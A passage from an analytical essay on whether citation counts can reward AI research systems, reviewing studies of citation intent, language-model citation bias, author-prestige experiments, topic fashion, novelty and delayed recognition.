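SciCite has no separate label for criticism, because "results comparison" covers both agreement and disagreement. A developer who wants to discount negative citations would need labels closer to scite's.

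Researchers usually report accuracy on these datasets as an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The original 2018 system scored 53 on ACL-ARC, and the best result that Koloveas and colleagues list is 76.5. On SciCite, scores rose from 84 in 2019 to 89.5. The best of the small open language models that Koloveas and colleagues tested scored 80.4 on SciCite with only a few examples in its instructions, and 86.8 after training on the dataset.

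A larger model doesn't always classify citations better. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, gave SciCite's sentences to Qwen3-Max without training it for the task, and it labelled 70.6% correctly. It did much better, with an average F1 of 89, when given whole paragraphs and a scheme that included a category for critique. But that score measures agreement with a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors and worked from the same instructions as the model. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) reached 91.3% accuracy by combining several models, though its categories were very unequal in size, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

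Criticism is hard to detect partly because scientists are polite about it. It may also come in the sentence after the citation, as when an author describes a group of methods as efficient and then begins the next sentence with "However".

A citation's intent also differs from its influence, since a passing background citation may refer to the idea that the whole paper depends on. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) therefore had language models rank all of a paper's references by their impact on it. With GPT-5.1, this method agreed with human labels of whether a citation was influential 78.6% of the time, while labeling every citation uninfluential would have agreed 67.1% of the time.

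They then used a smaller model to label citations of papers from 1996 and 2000 in about 46,000 later papers. It rated 17% to 19% of the citations as high impact and about half as low impact. These shares are close to the 17.6% and 54% in the survey, even though the fields and definitions differ. This is some evidence that authors' memories and the text of their papers give similar estimates of how common empty citations are.

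### Citations written by language models

Classifiers rely on the assumption that an author chose the words around a citation, which is becoming less reliable as researchers use language models to draft text and find references. To test how models write citations, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed one citing sentence at a time from 1,746 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2025 and asked six models to write a replacement. The models received the sentences immediately before and after the gap, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works to cite. Another model then labelled the human and machine sentences without access to the titles of the cited papers.

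Of the human-written citations, 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. For the six models, the contrasting share was between 10.7% and 17.2%. Five of the six wrote more supporting citations than the human authors, with GPT-5.1 reaching 41%. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting citations with supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting citations with contrasting ones.

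The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73% of a sample of 90 sentences, and the annotators disagreed with about a third of its "contrasting" labels. But the annotators also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for these sentences and found the same shift, with contrasting citations falling from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rising from 37% to 55%.

The models also tended to cite better-known work. For most types of citation, the papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by humans. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose less-cited work than humans did. The models almost never cited the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, while human authors did so in 7% to 10% of their citations. Citation counts would be a better proxy for quality if fewer citations were made as personal favours.

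It is unclear how far these results apply to real papers. A model that has to guess a missing sentence will naturally fall back on famous work, and it can't criticise a paper for reasons that only the authors know. These limits don't explain why the models added so much support, when support was almost as rare as contrast in the human sentences. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the time the study appeared. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made almost no difference to the tone.

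Evidence from real papers is mixed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of language-model writing in the abstracts of preprints up to June 2024 and compared authors' references before and after they seemed to adopt these tools. Relative to other authors, adopters cited work that was about 0.4 years younger and no more highly cited than before. The replacement sentences would suggest the opposite. But the comparison can't establish cause, and many authors in that period probably used the models to polish their prose and still chose the references themselves.

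*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for cited works that don't exist, a clear sign that the citing authors hadn't checked their references. It estimated that language models added about 147,000 such references in 2025 across three preprint servers and a large archive of journal articles. When the invented works were credited to real researchers, those researchers had 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, although Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

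Invented references do little direct damage to a reward, because a work that doesn't exist can't be a training example. The genuine references around them matter more. I think the two results are consistent if the bias grows as authors leave more of the choices to the model. A fully automated research system would make every choice itself, so the results for unchecked papers are probably the better guide to its behavior.

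Citations in such papers would reflect less independent judgement, because thousands of authors might be relying on the same few models. Those models tend to cite work that is already well known, which would strengthen cumulative advantage. Scores based on citation intent would also rise over time without any improvement in the cited papers. If a developer scored papers by supporting citations minus contrasting ones, 100 typical human citations would yield a score of about 2, while 100 written by GPT-5.1 would yield about 27. Comparing papers of the same age and field, as Tong and colleagues do, would remove some of this inflation but not the bias towards well-known work.

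### Weighting citations by intent

Intent labels could fix one fault in a citation reward, which is that criticism counts as praise. Suppose that paper A has 100 citations, of which 60 are critical, and paper B has 70, of which five are critical. A has the higher raw count, but B leads by 65 to 40 once the critical citations are removed. The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate. If it caught 80% of the critical citations and wrongly removed 10% of the others, B would still lead by about 60 to 48.

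However, few papers are likely to have such a hostile reception, and contrasting citations are often not hostile. Liu and colleagues classify a citation as contrasting if the citing paper uses the cited one as a baseline to improve on. Researchers choose baselines because they are strong or well known, so subtracting these citations could penalise some of the most useful papers in machine learning. Ding and colleagues avoid this by separating benchmarks from critiques. In their network of papers on three-dimensional image analysis, benchmarks were more than three times as common as critiques.

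Subtracting contrasting citations from supporting ones also leaves little data to work with. A typical paper with 50 citations would have about ten supporting ones, ten contrasting ones and 30 mentions. If the supporting and contrasting counts varied independently by chance, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so two equally good papers could easily score −4 and 5.

A system that lost reward whenever somebody disagreed with it would also have a reason to avoid bold or precise claims, since vague ones are harder to contradict. Collison and colleagues warn that authors could word their citations to raise or lower a particular paper's score, which would add to the existing ways of manipulating citations.

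The most serious limitation of intent labels is that an author who believes a false finding and builds on it will cite it approvingly, and even a perfect classifier will label that citation as supporting. Critical citations can help only after somebody has noticed the problem, and even after failed replications, only 12% of citations in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample acknowledged contrary evidence. Weighting by influence doesn't fix this, because a false result can be central to many projects. In alignment research, several findings may rest on the same mistaken assumption, and papers that share it would cite one another approvingly and raise one another's rewards.

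Intent labels might still help predict which findings will fail to replicate. Traders in the prediction markets had some idea which ones would fail, and authors with similar doubts may have hinted at them when they cited the work. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by classifying the citations that papers received before their replications appeared, and checking whether the papers that later failed had drawn more criticism. None of the intent studies described here compares its labels with replication results.

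## Experiments on author status and visibility

Papers by well-known scientists get more citations than papers by unknown ones, but this correlation has several possible causes. Well-known scientists may write better papers, which is presumably how many of them became known. Their reputation may also bring them money, equipment and strong students, which would make their next papers better. Or readers may notice and trust a paper more because of the name on it. A reward for quality should reflect the first two effects but not the third. Citation counts combine all three, and statistical controls don't help much because nobody can measure a paper's quality well enough to hold it constant.

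Experiments avoid this problem by changing the name or the visibility while the paper stays the same.

### A prize for the author of an existing paper

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied biologists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder. The appointment is a major honour and brings a large budget, so it could improve a scientist's later papers but not those already published. If the appointment raises citations to the earlier papers, the cause must be a change in how people see them.

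Azoulay and colleagues compared these papers with papers by 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same areas. Both papers in a pair had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors and list their scientist in the same author position. They then chose the candidate whose citations had followed the most similar path until the year before the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

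The appointment raised citations by 12% overall, MIT News reported when the study appeared in a journal in 2014. The working paper's averages are consistent with this. Ten years after the appointment, the new investigators' papers had gained about 39.6 citations each and the matched papers about 35.7, a difference of 11%. In a separate comparison, the working paper also reports a 12% advantage for papers that the winners wrote after their appointment. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when the matched papers had to come from the same journal, so comparing authors without comparing their papers exaggerates the effect of status.

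Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on existing papers small. Most of it came from papers published in the year just before the appointment. These gained 24 extra citations over ten years, a period in which similar papers averaged 68. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Older papers gained little or nothing.

Among the recent papers, the boost was about 2.6 citations a year in lower-impact journals and 1.3 in higher-impact ones. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for winners who had fewer citations beforehand. Readers seem to rely more on reputation when they can't easily judge the work. Alignment research is young and often hard to check, so status could matter more there.

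The recent papers also had the shortest citation histories, so their matches are the least reliable. The selection committee may have recognised promising papers that the matching missed. Azoulay and colleagues found that elite scientists contributed only a small part of the extra citations, so the committee wasn't just citing its own choices, but it could still have chosen well. On the other hand, the comparison scientists had won prizes too, so the difference between an unknown author and a famous one could be larger.

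### The same manuscript under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested a much larger difference in status. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper under Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The paper had not appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up the authors.

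In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named nobody and reviewers saw a name only on the manuscript:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The odds of avoiding a "reject" recommendation were about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name as with no name. Reviewers who saw his name also gave higher ratings for the novelty of the information and for how well the data supported the conclusions.

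Many journals name an author in the invitation to review, which changes who accepts. Among those who replied, about 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 29% when it named Inoua and 31% when it named no one. The reviewers who accepted despite seeing Inoua's name were more lenient, so his disadvantage relative to an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors, so it shows that a name can sway reviewers strongly, but not how much names matter for a typical submission.

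In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. One group could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each paper received two reviews from each group.

Reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, with the odds multiplied by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer would otherwise recommend a paper 25% of the time, these multipliers would raise the chance to about 35%, 35% and 41%, respectively. These effects are substantial but much smaller than the effect of Smith's name.

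The experiment stopped before the committee discussed the papers, so it didn't measure final decisions. Papers also weren't assigned to reviewers at random. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names made 22% fewer bids and favoured papers from top institutions. Some of them may have been assigned papers by authors whose earlier work they liked. *The role of author identities in peer review* also points to published concerns about the experiment's design and statistical methods.

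Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. In one, described by Tomkins and colleagues, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to an economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well under both, while those from the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) reports that a policy encouraging authors to remove their names lowered acceptance by 4.6% for middle-prestige authors and by a statistically insignificant 2.2% for high-prestige ones. Voluntary anonymity may have a weaker effect than compulsory anonymity because some authors will keep their names on.

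The most famous study of prestige in reviewing, by Peters and Ceci, is harder to interpret. They took twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions, replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. Nine papers went through full review unrecognised, and reviewers rejected eight of them. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers, as at NeurIPS, might explain many of the rejections.

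### Newcomers and incumbents

Visible names may also favour authors who already publish at a venue, whether or not they are famous. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers contributed a smaller share of articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after the study adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation. This could matter for a reward, since newcomers often bring ideas that a field lacks. But the conferences chose their own reviewing policies, and a close-knit community may both prefer visible names and attract fewer outsiders.

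Comparing a conference before and after it hides names doesn't settle whether reviewers favour incumbents. When a major database conference switched to double-blind review in 2001, Madden and DeWitt found no change in senior authors' success. Tung analysed the same data with a more standard statistical test and reached the opposite conclusion, as Tomkins and colleagues recount. Bias toward incumbents is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for bias toward fame.

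### A day at the top of a list

Visibility can affect citations even when readers learn nothing new about the author. Each weekday, arXiv, an online archive of research papers, announces new submissions in roughly the order they arrived. In the period that Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied, a paper submitted just after the 16:00 deadline appeared near the top of the next day's list. Many authors tried to take advantage of this. arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the half-hour after the deadline.

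Authors may save this effort for their best work, so a simple comparison of positions would be misleading. Haque and Ginsparg therefore treated astrophysics papers from the first ten minutes as deliberately timed and those submitted after the first half-hour as accidental. A later paper could still reach the top if few people had submitted before it. For two areas of high-energy physics, they used a single cutoff of twenty minutes. The table shows how much higher the median was for papers in first position than for papers further down:

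| Field | Citations, all first-position papers | Citations, accidental only | Early downloads, accidental only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| High-energy theory | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 46% |

Papers whose authors timed their submission did better than papers that landed in the same position by accident, so authors apparently have some idea which of their papers will attract citations. The gains from landing there by accident are large as percentages but amount to only a few citations. In high-energy theory, for example, a single day at the top raised the median citation count several years later from 8 to 11.

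The "accidental" papers may not be a fully random sample. In astrophysics, they took first place on only 147 of 777 days, which may have been unusually quiet days with less competition for attention. This explanation is less convincing in the two high-energy fields, where accidental papers came first on most days. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, also found that papers near the end of the high-energy lists had a boost almost as large as those at the top. Authors seeking attention are unlikely to aim for the end of a list, so this supports the view that position itself matters.

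A few extra readers could produce a few early citations, which then attract others, as in the urn model. But Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial by Davis and colleagues that made randomly chosen journal articles free to read. A year later, these articles had more downloads than the others but no more citations. Perhaps most of the extra readers don't write papers, or a year was too short to see an effect.

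### Eight parallel audiences

Nobody can rerun the history of science to see whether the same papers become famous, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a similar test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were split into eight separate "worlds", which all started with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

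The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the download counts. In the eight worlds where people could see them, better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Visible counts also made success more unequal, especially when the website listed the most downloaded songs first. In that version, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (maximum inequality), rose from 0.20 to 0.51. A song's share of all downloads averaged about 2.1% and typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, compared with about 0.4 points between two groups of people who couldn't see the counts. Luck therefore had a large effect on success, although the experiment covered only a fairly early period in each world.

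More time would help only partly. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to the data and used it to extrapolate from 2,500 listens to 100,000. In the model, listeners found more of the songs they liked, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens. But inequality also increased, and a song's share still differed by about 0.8 points between worlds.

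Krumme and colleagues also found that the counts and the order of the list affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Social information seems to affect how people judge research papers as well. Huber's reviewers rated the same manuscript differently depending on the author's name, even though they had the full text, and displaying low citation counts had a similar effect in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues. This may be because it is harder to tell whether a finance paper is right than whether you like a song.

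### Prestige in the training labels

A reward model that sees author names will probably learn to use them, because they help predict both acceptance and citations. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models acting as reviewers favoured prominent authors and elite institutions. Rewarding prestige wouldn't improve a research system's work, and it might teach the system to add impressive names and affiliations if the format allowed it.

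Removing names from the input is sensible, but it doesn't change the labels. If famous laboratories run larger experiments and their fame brings their papers extra citations, a model that reads only the text could learn to treat large experiments as a sign of quality. The text may even reveal who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software identified who wrote anonymised papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. A reward model wouldn't need to be this accurate, since recognising the kind of laboratory a paper came from could be enough to improve its predictions.

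Requiring a wide citation gap between paired papers gives the labels some protection against a single boost. An appointment that raised a paper from 68 citations to 92 would create a gap of 26% of the higher count, just short of the 30% that Tong and colleagues required for a training pair. The accidental boosts on arXiv were typically smaller than the eight-citation minimum that Tong and colleagues also set. A boost could still push a pair over the threshold if the papers already differed, and the advantages of fame can accumulate over a career. Acceptance labels are more exposed to status effects when venues show reviewers the authors' names, because a name can directly change a decision.

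Developers could reduce the problem by using acceptance decisions from double-blind venues, although preprints sometimes reveal the authors. For citations, they could pair papers by the same author from about the same time, which would hold the author's reputation mostly constant. This would leave fewer pairs and wouldn't remove the effects of a famous co-author or chance visibility on arXiv, but it would make the model less likely to reward prestige instead of quality.

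## Fashionable topics, novel work and delay in large citation records

Pairing papers by the same author wouldn't control for topic. A researcher who publishes one paper on a booming topic and another on a neglected one will usually get more citations for the first, even if the second is just as good. Randomly assigning topics to papers is difficult, so the evidence comes mostly from citation records covering millions of papers. Researchers can measure patterns in these records very precisely but can infer much less about their causes.

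### Topic size and growth

Suppose that a quiet topic and a booming topic in machine learning each had 100 papers last year, all equally good. This year researchers write 100 papers on the quiet topic and 1,000 on the booming one, and each new paper cites ten of last year's papers on its own topic, chosen at random. Last year's papers then receive

- quiet topic: 100 × 10 / 100 = 10 citations each, on average
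- booming topic: 1,000 × 10 / 100 = 100 citations each, on average

Field normalisation solves this problem if the database treats the topics as separate fields. A typical paper on either topic then scores 1. But if both topics belong to one field, the field average is 55 citations, so the typical scores are 0.18 and 1.82 and the tenfold gap remains.

Real citation data show the same tendency. Sjögårde and Didegah found that papers in fast-growing areas usually have more citations than their field's average, according to *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz, 2025). Many new papers in such areas have only a small existing literature to cite.

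The average paper on a large topic gets extra citations only while the topic is growing. If researchers write another 1,000 papers on the booming topic next year, those papers will divide their citations among this year's 1,000, and the average will fall back to 10. If researchers lose interest and write only 100, the average will fall to 1. A reward model trained on papers from the boom could therefore keep rewarding the topic after the extra citations have disappeared.

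A topic's size does help its best papers, however. If 5% of new papers cite a standard method, the paper that introduced it gains five citations a year on a topic with 100 new papers a year and 50 on a topic with 1,000. Dividing by the field average can't correct this, because the average may be the same for both topics.

Pairing papers by field and year, as Tong and colleagues did, doesn't remove this bias. If our two topics shared a field label, a typical pair with one paper from each would easily pass their filters, and the pair's label would favour the paper on the booming topic. Alignment research is exposed to this problem wherever a database files it under a broad category such as artificial intelligence.

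### Crowded fields

Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest. Electrical and electronic engineering, another of the ten, shows how the shares changed:

| New papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
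|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most cited papers also keep their positions for longer in larger fields. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between one year's 50 most cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1% of papers received about as many citations each year as the year before. Annual citations fell by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1%, and by nearly a quarter for those at the fifth percentile and below. At these rates, three papers that each receive 100 citations this year would receive about 100, 39 and 24 citations a year five years from now.

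Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on papers they already know, and that authors cite famous papers to show where their own work belongs. So many new ideas may also compete for attention at once that none spreads through the whole field. In support of this, experienced researchers cited the most famous papers more often as their fields grew, so the increase isn't just due to newcomers with different habits.

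A ranking could be stable simply because authors keep citing the same papers, as they would after an informational cascade, so its stability doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

Chu and Evans also argue that large fields produce fewer papers that change the direction of research. They used a disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it was based on. By this measure, the share of papers that were more disruptive than not fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 new papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000.

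This result is harder to interpret than the concentration of citations. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that 74% of "disruptive" citations were to papers that the citing authors had used as self-contained components. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cites a technique called layer normalisation in this way. Borrowing a tool is very different from overturning a field, so a lower disruption index doesn't necessarily mean that a field has stopped progressing.

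Fields tend to grow as they age, and age itself might concentrate citations. Chu and Evans found that field size still mattered after they adjusted for time, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

### AI use and the range of topics

Choosing a topic that earns a researcher more citations may be bad for science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for this conflict in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%).

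Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of the citation advantage came from writing more papers. Scientists who adopted AI early in their careers also led research projects 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues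 see as a sign that many researchers are working separately on the same popular problems.

The narrowing is small, and it was measured by comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Any collection of papers that share a method might cover a narrower range of topics than a general collection. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. They also left out computer science, and most of their data predate modern language models.

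They also found that a topic's earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much research using AI it attracted, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. A citation reward could likewise push an AI research system towards problems with convenient datasets. Because the reward scores each paper separately, the hundredth paper on a popular dataset can score as well as the first, and the reward gives the system no incentive to cover a wide range of topics.

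AI doesn't always narrow research, though. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, gave biologists predicted structures for proteins that had none. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins then increased by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but found no such shift in early-stage drug development. If data availability steers research, as Hao and colleagues think, a tool that fills gaps in the data should broaden research.

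### Unusual combinations

Citation counts may also undervalue original work, especially in the first few years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested this in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, using 661,643 papers published in 2001. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.

Some new combinations are more surprising than others. Two psychiatry journals might never have appeared in the same reference list, but pairing them wouldn't be very original. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan therefore recorded how often each journal had appeared alongside every other journal in the previous three years, and compared the two resulting profiles. A paper's novelty is

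novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity of the two profiles), over all new pairs

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two journals usually appear alongside the same other journals, and 0 if the journals they appear alongside do not overlap.

In 2001, Phiel and colleagues showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on a protein that controls gene activity. Their paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, and nine of the pairs were new. One new pair combined *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. These journals had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The total of 6.89 put the paper in the most novel 1% in its field. The discovery also suggested a possible cancer treatment, and the paper became one of the field's most cited 1%.

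Most papers (89%) had no new pairs at all. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan called the top 1% in each field highly novel and the remaining papers with new pairs moderately novel. They then estimated each group's odds of being among the most cited 1% in its field, adjusting for the number of authors, the length of the reference list and international collaboration. The table gives the difference from papers with no new pairs and counts the year of publication as year one:

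| Years of citations counted | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3% (not significant) | −10% |
| 5 | +17% | −4% (not significant) |
| 10 | +43% | +9% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

A reward based on two years of citations would discourage highly novel work, while one based on ten years would encourage it. But the effects are modest in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper had a 1% chance of reaching the top group, a comparable highly novel paper would have a chance of about 0.75% after two years and 1.6% after fifteen.

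Novel work was also riskier. After fifteen years, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds than ordinary papers of being in the most cited tenth rather than the middle, and 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth.

Most of the eventual success of highly novel papers came from outside their own fields. They had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields, but no clear advantage by citations from their own. A developer who counted only citations between machine-learning papers could miss most of the benefit of waiting. Acceptance by a prestigious journal wouldn't be a good substitute, since highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

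Wang, Veugelers and Stephan had no independent measure of quality, so the novel papers might have been worse, but they point out that poor quality wouldn't explain why these papers did better later. Their measure ignored new pairs that nobody used again within three years, which might have exaggerated the later success. They report that the results held without this rule.

Other measures of novelty can give different results. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan cite an earlier study by Azoulay, Güler and colleagues, which looked for unusual combinations of medical subject headings and found that papers with more of them had fewer citations. Counting new journal pairs also misses other kinds of originality, such as a new instrument or an unexpected observation. The measure might work particularly badly in machine learning, where a few conferences publish work on very different subjects.

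### Sleeping beauties

Some papers, known as sleeping beauties, attract almost no attention for decades and then become highly cited. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched for them among 22 million papers with at least one citation.

Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its count in its first year to its count in its best year. For each year in between, it divides the gap between the line and the actual count by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero), then adds up the results. If a paper's citations rise steadily from 0 to 50 over ten years, every gap is zero and the coefficient is zero. If it has no citations for ten years and then gets 50, the gaps are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, and the coefficient is 225. The thousand most extreme papers had coefficients of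 about 318 or more.

Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables, began to rise sharply only around 2002. Hao and colleagues list the technique among the AI methods that natural scientists use most. Citations to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete began to rise sharply around 1994.

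Researchers in other fields often seem to cause the change. About 80% of the top thousand papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits the evidence that novel papers succeed mainly outside their own fields.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, because the coefficients vary continuously. Simple models of cumulative advantage produce far fewer extreme cases than the real data contain, so some other change must be involved, such as the arrival of a new technology that makes an old method useful.

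Extreme cases of delayed recognition are still rare. In 2004, Anthony van Raan used stricter criteria and found that about 0.01% of papers met them, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. At that rate, the 2.1 million papers that Tong and colleagues started from would include about 210. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) notes that well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years.

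Waiting for neglected papers to be discovered is therefore not sensible. Van Raan found that a paper's chance of revival falls rapidly the longer it goes unnoticed, as he recalls in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). Filippo Radicchi, who worked with Ke, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper uncited after ten years to stay uncited forever. Mislabelling a few hundred papers would barely reduce a reward model's average accuracy, but it could matter if much of the value of research comes from a few exceptional papers.

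Academic citations can also miss early or late practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, for 852,919 biomedical papers, using citations from papers and patents separately. The correlation between the two coefficients was only 0.09, so papers that scientists were slow to cite were hardly more likely than others to be cited late in patents.

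### What early counts can predict

Early citations predict later ones for most papers, but they are least reliable for highly cited papers, which matter most to a reward. Wang (2013), in *Citation time window choice for research impact evaluation*, followed papers published in 1980 for 31 years, excluding self-citations, and found that early and total citation counts were less correlated among highly cited papers than among less cited ones. Reia and Fontanari's results for highly cited physics papers are consistent with this.

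Fields also differ in how quickly their papers are cited. Yearly citations commonly peak between two and five years after publication, and biochemistry and molecular biology are among the fastest fields. A two-year count may therefore include the peak in one field and miss it in another. But Wang found that citation speed varies even more within fields than between them, and that field normalisation doesn't make short windows more accurate. Normalisation divides every two-year count in a field by the same average, which doesn't help identify the papers that will still be useful in ten years.

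Chance alone makes short citation windows unreliable. Suppose one paper averages three citations a year and another averages two, and that citations arrive independently. After one year, the first paper will be ahead only 59% of the time, behind about 25% of the time and tied about 17% of the time. After ten years, it will be ahead about 91% of the time. Cumulative advantage probably makes the true figures worse.

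Machine learning moves faster than most fields, but the difference is hard to express as a single number. For papers published in 1980 that eventually reached the most cited 0.1% of their field, Chu and Evans's regression predicts that getting there typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 new papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Machine learning is now a very large field, so its most successful papers may become visible several times faster than those in a small one. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate concerns field size in general and excludes papers that never reached the top 0.1%.

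Rapid growth in the number of papers published can also hide declining interest in an older one. If 1% of ICLR's 12,000 submissions for 2025 cited a paper, followed by 0.6% of the 20,000 for 2026 and 0.2% of the 60,000 for 2027, it would receive 120 citations from each year's submissions, even though the share citing it fell by 80%. A developer could avoid this by dividing each year's citations by the number of new papers on the topic, though someone would have to decide which papers belong to the topic.

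### What delay means for training

Labels based on recent papers will be mostly noise, at least for papers with ordinary citation counts. Requiring a wide gap helps only partly. Tong and colleagues required a gap of at least eight citations, but in the example with three and two expected citations, fewer than one pair in a hundred would have a gap that wide after a year. Most of the recent pairs that do pass would contain a paper that was popular immediately, and novel papers are less likely to be. A stricter filter would therefore replace some of the noise with a bias against novelty.

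Older papers have more reliable citation counts but reflect older interests. At the end of 2026, the newest papers with five calendar years of citations are from 2022, and nearly all of them predate ChatGPT's release that November. With a ten-year window, the newest are from 2017, the year of the transformer paper. A reward model trained on these counts might learn the lasting value of clear questions and careful comparisons, but it would also learn which topics were popular before today's AI systems existed. Its training data would include few or no examples of alignment research on the systems that researchers most need to understand.

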